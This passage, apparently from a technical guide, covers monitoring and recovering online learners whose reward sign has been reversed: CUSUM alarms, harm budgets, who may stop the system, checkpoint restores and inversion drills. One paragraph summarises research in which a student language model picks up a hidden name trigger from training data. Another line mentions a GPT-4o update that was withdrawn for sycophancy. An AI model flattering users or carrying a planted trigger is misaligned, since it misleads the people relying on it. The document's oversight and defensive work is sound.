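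*Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method that Adobe built into its commercial testing service and tried on thousands of real experiments. A group sequential test, which spreads the permitted risk of a false alarm over a series of checks, may suit better when results arrive once a day. Spotify uses one, as it explains in *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*. The company also warned in July 2026 that most testing tools either overestimate the sample size an always-valid test needs or fail to adjust for repeated checks.

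The same bet can compare the live learner with a safe policy that no user sees. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, combine it with inverse propensity scoring. In a simplified form, each decision multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(wr − r)

where r is the result, λ is the size of the bet, and w is the safe policy's probability of choosing the logged action divided by the propensity. The stake grows if the safe policy would have earned more. In the earlier example, the learner showed action A 10% of the time and got clicks on 6% of those views, while B got clicks on 2%. If the safe policy is "always show A" and λ is 1/6, a click on A multiplies the stake by 2.5, a click on B multiplies it by 5/6, and a view without a click leaves it unchanged. The stake reaches 1,000 after about 3,100 decisions, which is three seconds of MSN-sized traffic plus the wait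 for clicks. As with any such estimate, the clicks must come from a path that does not share the learner's reward code.

Karampatziakis and colleagues tested their version on pictures of handwritten digits, where choosing an action meant guessing the digit. The better policy's accuracy was about 17 percentage points higher, and the method identified it after 657 decisions. A live A/B test needed only 440, but the policy under test made half of those decisions, and it could have been the worse one.

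Their proof assumes that a fixed policy collects the data, which is never true of an online learner. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) removes that assumption and also allows users' characteristics and tastes to drift. Its method still requires the learner to give a positive probability to every action the safe policy might choose, so it doesn't work with learners that never choose at random. It also assumes that past actions don't change who visits later or how they respond. If a reversed learner drives its keenest readers away, the comparison no longer shows what would have happened if the safe policy had run from the start.

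### The cumulative-sum chart

The gambler's bet suits a canary, which has a clear starting point, but it is a poor alarm for a system that has run well for months, because the stake shrinks while the system is healthy. After 1,000 healthy clicks, or about 20 minutes, the stake is so small that the alarm would take about 1,160 clicks to detect a halved click rate, instead of 122.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by never letting good results build up a credit. At each reading the software calculates

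S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

where z is the shortfall from the normal value, measured in standard errors, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h, which JMP's *One sided CUSUM charts* calls the decision interval. The usual settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5, according to the documentation of SigmaXL, a statistics add-in. The allowance should be half the shift that the team most wants to catch.

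Here is a short run of invented readings:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall z | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Sum S | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 5.1 |

The alarm sounds at the seventh reading, although no reading is more than 2.1 standard errors from normal. An alarm that required a single reading more than 3 standard errors from normal would not have sounded.

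Engineers judge such a chart by its average run length, which is the average number of readings before a false alarm, and by its delay after a real change. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes these as competing goals. One of the three main design methods that SAS, another maker of statistics software, lists is to choose h and k to give the run lengths the team wants. A standard approximation for independent, normally distributed readings shows how lopsided the trade is:

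| Limit h | Readings before a false alarm | At one reading every five minutes | Delay for a shift of one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 940 | 3.3 days | 10 readings, or 52 minutes |
| 10 | about 141,000 | 16 months | 20 readings, or 1.7 hours |

Doubling the limit from h = 5 to h = 10 doubles the delay but makes false alarms 150 times rarer. Both charts detect large faults quickly. In the 1% canary, a fall from 4% to 2% is a shift of about four standard errors per five-minute reading, which the chart with h = 5 detects in about two readings and the chart with h = 10 in about three.

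Real readings are often neither normal nor independent. *E-detectors* (2022) constructs charts of this type that guarantee a minimum average run length without either assumption. They can also combine several detectors tuned to different sizes of fault, and each needs only a fixed amount of memory, as *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes. JMP describes another option, restarting the sum partway to the limit. This would help after a repair because the alarm would sound again sooner if the repair had failed.

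### CUSUM at Meta

*FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Meta that uses CUSUM to find software changes that waste computing power. It monitors about 800,000 series of measurements, such as processor use and error rates. Like a monitor of a learner's objective, it has to find small, lasting shifts in noisy data.

On one service, which ran on more than half a million servers, the first stage found 3.96 million possible shifts in a month. Filters reduced these to about 200. The most effective filter removed 99.7% of the total by discarding shifts that went away by themselves. Others removed daily and weekly patterns and merged alarms that probably had the same cause. The engineers received 217 reports, including a few slow trends from a separate detector. They judged 49 to be real and 21 to be false. They marked another 123 as resolved without saying whether they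 were real, so the share of false alarms is unknown.

In 2023 the same service had four recorded performance incidents. FBDetect caught two of them, but the developers did not act in time. For the third, nobody had connected the relevant measurement to FBDetect, and the fourth did not involve a change in code or settings. Across Meta, the team found one incident in three years where a filter had wrongly discarded a real fault.

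Meta's most useful filter would be too slow for some online learners. To find shifts as small as 0.005%, FBDetect waits up to six hours to see whether they persist, and MSN's learner would release 72 policies in that time. The same service also has a faster detector that runs every half hour and looks only for shifts of 3% or more. A learner's team can also use a fast alarm for large drops and a slower one for small drops.

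### Slow faults, small groups and changing seasons

A slow inversion can escape an alarm that compares today with yesterday, because the baseline falls along with the measurement. FBDetect's detector for gradual trends compares the start of a period with its end. Its baseline is the mean at the start of either its historical or its recent window, and its current value is the mean at the end of either the recent window or the one after it. In both cases it uses the value that makes the change look smaller, so a brief spike is less likely to count as a trend. As a result, it only partly counts a decline that began before the recent window, so a learner's alarm also needs a fixed reference from a known good period. Early detection matters because, in the simplified model of Rad and colleagues, a well-trained system with a reversed reward deteriorates slowly at first and then very fast.

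Averages can also hide a fault that affects few users. Atlassian's *Catching and mitigating performance regressions at scale in Jira Cloud* reports that company-wide figures tend to hide problems that affect only a few large customers. Suppose a fault halves the click rate in one region with 2% of the traffic. The overall rate falls from 4% to 3.96%, and by the rule above a team would need 3.84 million decisions per group to detect the drop. If the team monitors the region separately, it needs 1,536 decisions per group from that region, or about 77,000 per group overall, 50 times fewer.

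Watching 50 regions separately creates 50 chances of a false alarm. Dmitriev and colleagues point out that with ordinary 5% tests, one segment in 20 will look significant by chance, and they recommend a stricter threshold for each segment. With the gambler's bet, raising the alarm level from 1,000 to 50,000 keeps the total false-alarm risk for all 50 regions at 1 in 1,000, and each alarm needs only 57% more clicks.

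The click rate also rises and falls with the hour, the weekday and the news. A CUSUM that compares it with a fixed 4% would raise a false alarm every quiet night, so it should instead track the difference from a comparison group measured at the same time. The click-by-click bet is already protected against these shifts. If a dull news day halves the click rate in both groups, clicks arrive more slowly, but each is still equally likely to come from either group. Lindon and Malek develop tests of this type in *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data* for counts whose underlying rates change over time, such as sign-ups or software errors in a canary.

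### The harm budget

How fast an alarm has to be depends on how much damage the fault does in the meantime:

harm = affected decisions per minute × extra harm per decision × detection time

A fall from 4% to 2% loses an extra 0.02 clicks per decision. The table uses 1,000 decisions a second, a ten-minute join window and the sample sizes above. In the last row, the comparison group is a permanent 1% of users. It needs only half the usual sample because the other group is large enough to estimate its rate almost exactly.

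| Users with the faulty policy | Time until the alarm | Clicks lost if software responds at once | Clicks lost if a person takes 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36 minutes | 43 | 61 |
| 1% | 12.6 minutes | 150 | 330 |
| 10% | 10.3 minutes | 1,230 | 3,030 |
| 99% | 11.3 minutes | 13,400 | 31,200 |

A larger canary gathers data faster but harms more people per minute, so the system loses about 31 clicks while gathering 1,536 decisions, whatever the canary's size. The remaining loss, from the join window and the response time, grows in proportion to the canary's size. The best canary is therefore the smallest one that can finish its test in a reasonable time. If the canary has its own learner, it also needs enough traffic to learn from the faulty reward.

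If the team decides that no fault should lose more than 500 clicks, a 1% canary stays within that limit even when a person handles the response, but a 10% canary exceeds it even when the response is automatic. After a full release, no alarm can keep losses within the limit, because the system loses almost 12,000 clicks during the ten-minute wait for results alone. The team then has to restrict how bad the policy can get in that time.

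If each faulty policy is worse than the last by the same amount, the total harm grows with the square of the detection time, so halving the delay prevents three quarters of the harm. If an alarm takes 74 minutes, the learner releases 14 further policies at MSN's pace but only one on an hourly schedule. The slower schedule helps only if the team also limits how far one update can move the policy, because a single hourly update could otherwise go as far wrong as 12 small ones.

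Lost clicks are a mild harm. In the earlier feed example, a reversed penalty raised reports from 1 to 20 per thousand views, which is 1,140 extra reports a minute at full traffic. A team would presumably set a much tighter budget for extra reports than for lost clicks.

### Which alarms should act without a person

An automatic response avoids the delay of waiting for a person, but it also acts on false alarms. With nearly all users affected, a 15-minute delay loses about 17,800 clicks. Suppose a false alarm replaces the learner with the editors' fixed choice for an hour, and the click rate for that choice is half a percentage point lower. The false alarm then loses 18,000 clicks. In this example, the response should be automatic if more than about half of the alarms are real.

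Whether it reaches that standard depends on how common real faults are. Suppose the objective reverses once a year. The CUSUM with h = 5 would give about 112 false alarms a year, so fewer than one warning in a hundred would be real. With h = 10, it would give fewer than one false alarm a year, and more than half of the warnings would be real. Alarms at h = 10 could therefore trigger action without human review, while alarms at h = 5 could prompt a human check or pause the learner's updates. Pausing disrupts little but leaves the current policy in place.

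Warnings during a release are more likely to be right, because faults are more common then. Spotify reported in August 2026 that it rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrail metrics detect a regression. These are ordinary product experiments, but they suggest that a guardrail alarm in a canary is often right. Automatically rolling back a 1% canary also does very little harm when the alarm is false.

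People soon stop reading an alarm that is nearly always false. Knight Capital's staff ignored 97 e-mails on the morning of its loss, and Meta's engineers silenced the data alerts that came before GATE. Two remedies are to raise the limit and to send a single warning per fault, since one reversed sign can trip the alarms for clicks, return visits and every region at once. On the Meta service described above, the first round of merging removed 72% of the remaining reports. Meta's *Preventing performance regressions with Health Compass and Incident Tracker* also attributes a significant reduction in distracting alerts to two tools that replaced a large collection of separate ones.

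## Stopping the learner and restoring a good state

When an alarm reveals that an online learner's objective was reversed, correcting the setting is not enough, because the learner has already trained on the bad records. The correction would be enough in a ranking system with fixed predictions.

### What the fault leaves behind

The first trace is in the model's weights, the numbers that determine the policy. If the news site's learner has spent an hour learning to favour unpopular topics, it will still favour them immediately after engineers repair the click log.

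The optimiser, which turns the model's errors into changes to its weights, also stores information from earlier records. Tang, Sathiamoorthy and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems*, describe a model that ranks videos on YouTube. It trains on records from old to new, though not in the strict order of pure online learning. Its optimiser, Adagrad, makes two calculations for each weight w at every update:

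G ← G + g²

w ← w − η × g/√G

Each update changes a weight by ηg/√G, where g is the gradient, η is the learning rate and G is a running total of squared gradients, which never shrinks. Suppose G is 100 when the reward changes sign. The model's predictions are now wrong, and 1,000 updates with gradients of about 1 raise G to 1,100. Steps are then √11, or about 3.3, times smaller than they would have been. If engineers restored the old weights but kept the new G, the model's predictions would look normal, but it would adapt at less than a third of its proper speed.

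The fault also remains in the stored training data. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an online learner that refitted its model every Sunday on all the data collected so far. If one week's rewards had been wrong, every later fit would have used them.

Finally, other models may have trained on the learner's outputs, and adding good data doesn't always fix them. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with fine-tuned language models, which are not online learners. A "teacher" model with instructions to answer in German wrote number sequences for a user called Michael. A "student" model trained on a few thousand of these sequences still answered in English. When the researchers added sequences that the same teacher had written for other users without the German instruction, the student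 answered in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael. The student apparently learned from the contrast between the two sets of sequences. A reversed reward is a different kind of fault, but the experiment is a reason to retrain affected models without the bad data instead of diluting it.

### The recovery procedure

Suppose that at 14:00 a release reverses the sign in the code that calculates the news site's rewards after the ten-minute join window. An alarm sounds at 14:30. The operators then take these steps:

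1. **Stop the updates.** The policy stops getting worse, while logging continues. The operators save a copy of the faulty state so that engineers can study it later.
2. **Serve the fallback policy.** This is a simple rule that the team approved in advance, such as the editors' fixed choice. It is necessary because stopping the updates leaves the bad policy in service.
3. **Date the fault from the change record.** The alarm sounded at 14:30, but the release went out at 14:00. A decision made at 13:50 received its reward at 14:00, so the bad records start with decisions from 13:50.
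4. **Restore the checkpoint and the settings together.** The 13:55 checkpoint is safe. It should contain the weights, the optimiser's state, the position in the learning-rate schedule and any limits on predictions. Knight Capital's staff reverted code but not the flag that controlled it, and made their losses worse.
5. **Quarantine the later data.** The operators label the affected records and block every training program from reading them, but don't delete them. They do the same for anything computed from these records, such as popularity counts.
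6. **Recompute the rewards** from raw outcomes, if the system kept them.
7. **Replay the corrected records** through the restored learner, which still serves no users.
8. **Release the result in stages**, and compare it with the fallback policy on raw outcomes.

A recent checkpoint may itself be bad. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, the version it restored was reportedly already too sycophantic. Keeping the last good configuration only when a new one is unreadable, as Cloudflare's servers do, would not protect against a reversed sign, because a configuration with that error is still readable.

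If the change record contains no likely cause, the team can run a binary search over the checkpoints. It takes the policy from the middle of the suspect period, scores it on raw clicks from the hour after its release, and compares it with the safe policy on the same records. If the middle policy is good, the fault came later. A week at MSN's pace produces 2,016 policies, and 11 comparisons can find the first bad one, provided the fault persisted once it began.

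The Microsoft system of Agarwal and colleagues already has most of the functions needed for a replay. After a crash, its learner loads the last checkpoint and replays later records from queues that hold up to seven days of data. After an inversion, this automatic recovery would load a bad checkpoint and train on the bad rewards again, so operators would have to choose an older checkpoint and supply corrected records. For a fault more than a week old, they would need the system's separate long-term store.

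New records also keep arriving during replay, which lengthens it. If the learner processes 2,000 records a second and the site produces 1,000, the backlog shrinks by only 1,000 a second, so catching up after a six-hour fault would take six hours.

### Why the logged choices may remain usable

A reversed reward misleads the learner about which actions are good. It doesn't change the fact that the learner chose a given action with a given probability, or what the user did next. If the raw outcome is available, the record can therefore be as valid as one from a day when the reward was correct.

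Inverse propensity scoring corrects for how often the policy chose each action, so its estimates are right on average whether a good policy or a reversed one made the choices, but their precision differs. In the earlier example, a healthy learner shows the best topic on about 75% of views, and a reversed one shows it on about 8%. With a click rate of 5%, the variance that each record adds to the estimate for "always show the best topic" rises from 0.064 under the healthy policy to 0.604 under the reversed one. An hour of traffic under the reversed policy therefore gives an estimate about as precise as six minutes under the healthy one.

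This argument fails if the fault also corrupted the actions, the propensities or the context, or if the reversed policy drove some readers away.

Recomputing a reward requires the parts that went into it. The learner in the dental trial had the reward

R = Q − C

where Q is the quality of a participant's brushing in seconds and C is a cost for sending a prompt to someone who has recently had many. Suppose a bug turned the minus into a plus. A session with a quality of 120 and a cost of 20 would earn 140 instead of 100, and the learner would seek out the people it had already bothered most. The trial's database stored the quality, the cost and the reward in separate fields, so its engineers could have corrected every record. From a stored total of 140 alone, they could not have told how much was cost. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement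 Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, explain that the team kept all the raw sensor information behind the reward because the trial's main analysis concerned brushing quality, not the reward. The team also saved the propensities, the random seeds and the versions of the code.

A complete reversal is easier to correct, since multiplying the stored reward by −1 is enough.

### Leaving bad data out

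Google advises its advertisers against part of this procedure. Its Smart Bidding service sets bids using records of conversions, such as purchases, and keeps adjusting them as results arrive, much like an online learner. Google's *New data exclusion controls for Smart Bidding* (2021) introduced a tool for quarantining bad data, such as when a broken website tag under-reports conversions for three days. The advertiser marks a period, and Smart Bidding ignores the clicks from that period and their conversions, though the advertiser's reports still include them.

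Google's *About data exclusions* extends the exclusion back from the start of a fault by the typical conversion delay. For example, if uploads failed from October 15 to 18 and customers typically take five days to convert, the exclusion should run from October 10 to 18. Google suggests covering at least 90% of the affected clicks. Bidding should begin to settle after a few days, but if the fault affected a week or more of clicks, fluctuations may last for one or two conversion cycles.

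Google generally recommends against adding the missing conversions later, because this can directly affect bidding. An advertiser who has excluded the period may add them for reporting after at least five days, but should leave the exclusion in place.

The advice makes sense for advertisers, who can't restore an earlier state of Google's model or choose when it reads the data. A running learner might treat a late batch of conversions as a real surge. A team that controls its own learner can avoid this by replaying the corrected records offline from a clean checkpoint. If the team is unsure of the correction, leaving the data out is safer. Losing an hour of records does little harm to a busy site, but a second mistake in the reward could start the problem again.

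### Waiting for the learner to recover

The simplest alternative is to correct the setting and let new data outweigh the old. How long that takes depends on how the learner weights past data.

If the learner keeps a running average and moves it 0.001 of the way towards each new result, the old data have a weight of 0.999ⁿ after n updates. That weight falls to one half after 693 updates and to 1% after about 4,600. With one update every five minutes, this takes 2.4 days and 16 days respectively.

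The same slow rate limits how fast the fault affects the average. After one day, reversed results would make up 25% of the average, too little to change the order of the topics. After two weeks, they would make up 98%, and the correct order would not return until 2.3 days after the repair.

With equal weighting, old data lose influence only as new data accumulate. One bad day carries 10% of the weight after 10 days and still carries 1% after 100 days.

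These figures assume that evidence about every topic arrives at the same rate, but a reversed policy gathers little data on the good topics. If the learner updates its estimate for a topic only when it shows that topic, the best topic gets about a ninth of its usual updates, so the learner is slowest to correct the estimate that matters most. A learner that never chooses topics at random might not recover at all.

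Models at YouTube haven't always recovered from training failures. In what Tang and colleagues call micro-divergence, the model's training error jumps and then returns to normal, and the recovered model can be as good as one that never had the problem. In full divergence, the model's predictions become no better than random, and further training doesn't restore them. One reason is that the model uses shared layers to predict several outcomes, so bad gradients from one task can disturb the others. Although these failures were numerical and didn't involve reversed objectives, they show that more training on correct data doesn't always repair a damaged model.

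| Choice | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the setting and keep learning | A brief fault with little effect on the policy | Users get a damaged policy for an uncertain time |
| Restore without replay | Tasks where tastes change slowly | The policy lacks everything learned since the checkpoint |
| Restore and replay corrected records | A fault with a known start and raw outcomes on file | Takes the most time and needs complete logs |
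| Train a new model from the start | Busy systems that learn quickly | Poor choices at first, unless the model trains out of sight |

For news, an old checkpoint without replay is a bad choice because policies go out of date quickly. A new model may be better, since MSN's learner needed only about a minute of data to overtake the editors' ordering. Complex would need almost two days to collect as much data.

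### Fallbacks in two clinical trials

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of fallbacks for online learners, drawn from two health trials. In Oralytics, 79 people at risk of dental disease received an electric toothbrush with sensors. For 70 days, the learner decided twice a day whether to send each person a prompt about brushing. MiWaves enrolled 122 people aged 18 to 25 who used cannabis regularly, and the learner decided whether to send them prompts to help them cut down. Each took part for 30 days. The learner updated daily, and its reward was the participant's engagement with the app.

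Both teams sorted possible faults into three levels before the trials began:

- Red faults harm participants' experience or make the data useless for research, and need immediate attention.
- Yellow faults stop the learner from updating or from choosing actions with its current policy. Engineers have more time to fix them because a fallback protects the participants.
- Green faults are gaps in the written record that could mislead later analysis.

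*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) lists the red limits for Oralytics and MiWaves. In Oralytics, staff checked by hand for anyone who had received a prompt at every decision point for seven days, or at none. MiWaves sent an automatic e-mail if more than 80% or fewer than 20% of active participants received a prompt at one decision point. It applied the same limits to each person over seven days and also checked that every propensity lay between 0.2 and 0.8.

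None of these red checks on prompts or propensities ever found a fault, and they would be weak protection against a reversed objective. Both learners' code kept every propensity between 0.2 and 0.8, so a reversed learner could send prompts with probability 0.8 where it should use 0.2 and still be within the permitted range. The range also limits the harm, because even a fully reversed learner would take the better action with probability at least 0.2 and would keep collecting evidence about it.

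Oralytics had fallbacks for both choosing actions and learning. Every morning, the learner prepared a 70-day schedule starting that day, which the participant's phone fetched when they opened the app. The first day's choices used current information. For roughly the next two weeks, the learner applied its policy to the last known brushing quality and assumed that the participant had not opened the app. After that, it chose actions at random with a probability of 0.5. If the phone could not get a new schedule, it followed the latest one it had. If the learner could not build a schedule from its policy, it chose every action at random with a probability of 0.5. If a record was missing or malformed, the system stored what it had but did not train on it.

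MiWaves had no stored schedule. When its learner could not choose, another part of the system sent prompts at random, again with probability 0.5. When an update failed, the learner kept its last policy.

Random assignment has an advantage over a fixed rule because the propensity is known and each action gets half the data, but it is suitable only if both actions are harmless. For example, rebooting an unresponsive machine after a random wait would be a poor fallback. The data centre in Agarwal and colleagues' study already had a fixed rule of waiting ten minutes before rebooting. That rule also provides useful data, because when a machine recovers after six minutes, operators learn what would have happened with any shorter wait.

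All three Oralytics fallbacks came into use. Trella and colleagues recorded each occasion:

| Fault | When | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner's service was down | Two days in November 2023 and two in January 2024 | 23 and 24 | Latest schedule on the phone |
| The learner could not read its database | One day each in October, November and February | 1, 1 and 5 | Random choice at 0.5 |
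| App data were missing or malformed | Six days in November and two in December | 1 each time | Record stored but not used for training |

One of the data faults happened because the learner sent too many requests as more people joined, and the system supplying the data began to ignore the requests. The team had not found the cause of the database failures when it described them.

In MiWaves, the fallbacks handled three cases in which the learner crashed or did not respond. Once, the computer ran out of memory during the daily update. Because the learner had not marked the update as successful, it restarted with the previous policy and updated normally the next day. After two memory failures, the team added a red alert for low memory, which later went off once during the trial.

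The fallbacks missed some other faults. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants without updating the learner's list, so the learner gave one participant the action meant for another. Engineers fixed this within a day, but such records would be unsafe to train on even with correct rewards, because the propensity may belong to the wrong person. In another case, an empty response about one participant stopped the learner from updating its record of the time of day, which made all later values for that person wrong until engineers added a label. A restart alone would not have corrected the stored value.

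Oralytics also lost the data of 7 of its 79 participants because an engineering fault caused the data to be saved incorrectly. A fallback can keep sending prompts without saving the records the system needs to learn from them.

The trials are good evidence that planned fallbacks work during crashes and data faults in small, slow learners, but they provide no evidence about inversions because none occurred. Trella and colleagues define a failure of learning as a technical one, such as malformed input, and exclude logical problems such as a bad starting point. A reversed reward arrives in the correct format, so it would have triggered none of the three fallbacks.

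### When a fallback does harm

In *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson argues that fallbacks often make failures worse. Around 2001, Amazon's website began showing shipping speeds for its products. Each web server kept a cache, a local store of recent answers, because the central database could not handle all the requests. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly.

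This fallback worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database, and the load locked it up. The failure took down the whole website, when it should have hidden only the shipping speeds. It also stopped Amazon's warehouses worldwide, because they used the same database. Although this system was not a learner, a news site could fail in the same way if its fallback queried a central database for the editors' choice.

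Oralytics had a milder case, in which a precaution against communication failures caused prompts to be lost. The program that collected the schedules did not wait long enough for all of them and sent blank ones to some participants. The learner was working correctly, and staff noticed the problem only because very few people had prompts scheduled.

Amazon prefers to make the main system more reliable or, if a fallback is essential, to use it continually in production. An online learner can easily do the latter by giving the permanent comparison group the fallback policy every day. If that group is 1% of users, this would expose a broken fallback but not one that fails under full load, as Amazon's did. Storing the editors' choice on every server in advance removes that danger. Amazon similarly sends some security credentials to machines ahead of time, and they stay valid for many hours.

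The argument against fallbacks is weaker when a learner's objective is reversed than when a service crashes. A crashed service can show an error or ask the user to try again, but a learner with a reversed objective keeps serving users, so its operators need something to replace it with.

### Who may stop the system

After the 2019 sign flip, OpenAI suggested a stop cord for its labellers, based on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets production-line workers stop the line when they see a problem.

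If many people have a stop button, someone will sometimes press it needlessly. If each of 20 labellers independently has a 1% chance of doing so on a given day, the chance of at least one needless stop that day is 18%. Requiring two people to agree reduces this to 1.7%. This requirement would hardly have delayed a stop in 2019, when every continuation was explicit. When only one labeller is working at night, a single vote would have to be enough.

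The harm from a needless stop depends on whether it replaces the learner or only pauses its updates. At MSN's traffic, replacing a healthy learner with the editors' choice for an hour lost 18,000 clicks in the earlier example. Pausing the updates for an hour would lose roughly 800 to 2,400, if a policy loses 1% to 3% of its clicks for each hour of age. It therefore seems reasonable to let any labeller, editor or support worker pause the updates, but to let only the engineer on duty and reliable automatic alarms switch to the fallback. If the fault could injure someone, the wider group should be able to do both.

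Clinical trials have a further reason to limit improvised decisions. Trella and colleagues explain that researchers register a trial's design in advance, and unplanned changes to the learner make the trial harder to replicate. In Oralytics, staff contacted the engineers when they saw too many or too few prompts, while the fallbacks ran automatically under rules written beforehand. The same method would work for a stop button if the team writes down in advance who may press it and what happens next.

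Restarting needs stricter rules than stopping because a mistaken restart exposes users to the reversed policy again, while a mistaken pause loses only a few clicks. One named person should approve the restart after checking that the restored checkpoint predates the fault and that the quarantine covers every affected record.

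## Drills, incident records and legal duties

Whoever approves a restart has to trust the alarms, the checkpoint and the quarantine, which a team can test only by using them. In a drill, the team reverses the reward in an isolated copy of the system and measures how long its tests, alarms and staff take to find and undo the fault.

### Running an inversion drill

The copy needs its own queues, model store and passwords so that nothing it learns can reach users. This takes little work with the Microsoft system. Agarwal and colleagues report that a customer can set up the whole learning loop in its own cloud account in about six minutes, and the live queues already hold up to a week of traffic to replay. The Microsoft-hosted version would be less suitable for a drill because several customers' learners share its machines.

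The drill organiser starts two copies from the same checkpoint and feeds both the same recorded traffic. One copy, the control, keeps the correct reward. The organiser reverses the reward's sign in the other copy at a time the staff don't know. The control shows how often the alarms sound without a fault, and it later serves as the model that a perfect recovery would reproduce.

A serious limitation of replayed traffic is that recorded visitors can't respond to headlines they never saw. Both copies train on the logged choices and propensities, so the faulty copy learns to favor unpopular topics. But the logged clicks come from the original page, so a chart of total clicks stays flat. An alarm based on this chart would fail the drill even if it worked perfectly on the live site.

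The remedy is to count only the views where the live system picked a topic at random and the copy picks the same one. On the news site, 33% of views are random and a quarter of those match, which leaves about 83 views a second at 1,000 views a second. The click rate on these views is an unbiased estimate of what the copy would have earned. In the earlier four-topic example, reversing the reward lowers this rate from 4.5% to 2.5%. Detecting that drop takes about 860 matching views, or ten seconds of traffic, after the ten-minute join window. The copies also need a new application ID, because the Microsoft system uses the ID to seed its random choices. A copy with the live ID would make choices correlated with the live ones, which would bias the count.

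A drill needs several runs, because if an early test catches the fault, the run won't show whether the later alarms work. The organiser first sends the reversed sign through the normal release process, where a pre-release test should block it. The next run skips that test, and each later run also skips whichever test blocked the fault in the previous one, until the fault reaches the learner. The organiser then repeats the process with the alarms, each time silencing the one that sounded first in the previous run.

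Finally, the staff carry out the recovery procedure without being told what changed. To check the restored checkpoint, they send 10,000 saved requests through it with the original application ID and random seeds. The actions and propensities should exactly match those logged before the fault. The staff then replay the corrected records and compare the result with the control. They should let both copies learn for another hour and compare them again, to catch a damaged optimiser. If the learner runs on several machines and its results vary between identical runs, a second control copy shows how much difference is normal.

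### The scorecard

Each system's time limits should come from its own harm budget. In this example, a reversal that reduces clicks by 0.02 per decision loses 1,200 clicks a minute at full traffic. If the team accepts a loss of 20,000 clicks, it has about 16 minutes from the first faulty policy to the fallback. The scorecard below allots 13 of those minutes to the alarm and 3 to the response.

| Check | Pass if |
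|---|---|
| Isolation | The drill changed no live setting, record or checkpoint |
| Pre-release tests | At least two different tests block the reversed sign |
| First alarm | It sounds within 13 minutes of the first faulty policy |
| Second alarm | With the first one silenced, an alarm from another data source sounds within 30 minutes |
| Control copy | No alarm sounds |
| Stop | The fallback policy serves all traffic within 3 minutes of the alarm, including when the usual login system is down |
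| Diagnosis | Staff name the faulty change and the first wrong record within an hour |
| Quarantine | It covers every record with a reversed reward, and no other training program can read them |
| Restored checkpoint | All 10,000 saved requests get the original action and propensity |
| Recovered learner | It matches the control, both at once and after another hour of learning |
| Incident record | An engineer who missed the drill can repeat the recovery from it |

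Passing one drill is weak evidence that a system will catch such faults. Even after ten consecutive passes, it could still miss about one in four (0.74¹⁰ is about 5%). Showing that it misses fewer than one in twenty, with the same 95% confidence, takes 59 consecutive passes. Automated checks could reach that number in two months by running every night. Checks that involve people are harder to repeat, and a team may manage only two a year. These figures also assume that real faults resemble the ones in the drill, so the organiser should vary the drill faults, for example by reversing a single penalty or the rewards from one region.

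### Published evidence on drills

The most relevant recent drill took place at Cloudflare, although it runs a content network rather than an online learner. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, so a network-wide outage can lock engineers out of the tools they need to fix it. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and it covered few tools. After two outages in late 2025, the company built backup ways to log in to 18 key services. Small teams practised with them, and on April 7, 2026, more than 200 staff took part in a drill across the engineering department. A separate team practised writing updates for customers. Cloudflare did not publish how long anything took or what went wrong, so the drill shows that a large company finds such exercises worthwhile but does not show that they shorten outages. The drill is why the scorecard tests the stop control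 without the usual login.

The evidence on online learners covers only parts of the sequence from fault to alarm to recovery. Agarwal and colleagues put faults into a day of MSN records, but measured only forecast errors and did not test alarms or staff. Gou and Lu corrupted training runs in simulated control tasks. Real crashes tested the fallbacks in the two health trials that had them. None of these projects reported reversing a reward on purpose to see whether a deployed learner's operators would notice and recover. Companies may run such drills privately, but until one publishes its results, the time limits in any scorecard are based on calculation.

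### What an incident record must hold

After a drill or a real fault, the team records what happened in enough detail for someone else to check the repair. In the example from the recovery procedure, a release reversed the news site's rewards at 14:00. Suppose the fallback took over at 14:33 and engineers corrected the code at 15:00.

| Entry | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The change | Old and new values, version, approver, time it reached each server | Reward code with a reversed sign, all servers, 14:00 |
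| First effect | The first wrong record and the first policy trained on it | Decision made at 13:50; policy released at 14:05 |
| Detection | Who or what noticed, and which checks should have but didn't | Click alarm at 14:30; the ordering test did not run |
| Affected decisions | How many users got a faulty policy, and how many records got a wrong reward | 1.7 million decisions; 3.6 million records |
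| Data removed | The exact range, every copy of it, and whether it came back after correction | Decisions from 13:50 to 14:50 |
| Models retrained | The checkpoint restored, and every other model that read the bad data | 13:55 checkpoint; the newsletter's ranking model |

The two counts under "affected decisions" differ because users were harmed and records were corrupted over different periods. Between 14:33 and 14:50, visitors saw the editors' choice and were not harmed, but the faulty code still reversed the rewards in their records. A team that quarantined only the records from the period of bad service would leave these reversed rewards in the training data.

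Changes that nobody records are hard to reconstruct. TrackRevenue, an advertising firm that used the Microsoft system, already had its own method for calculating click statistics. Agarwal and colleagues needed several weeks to reproduce the statistics consistently, partly because the method had changed over time and the researchers got different details at different points.

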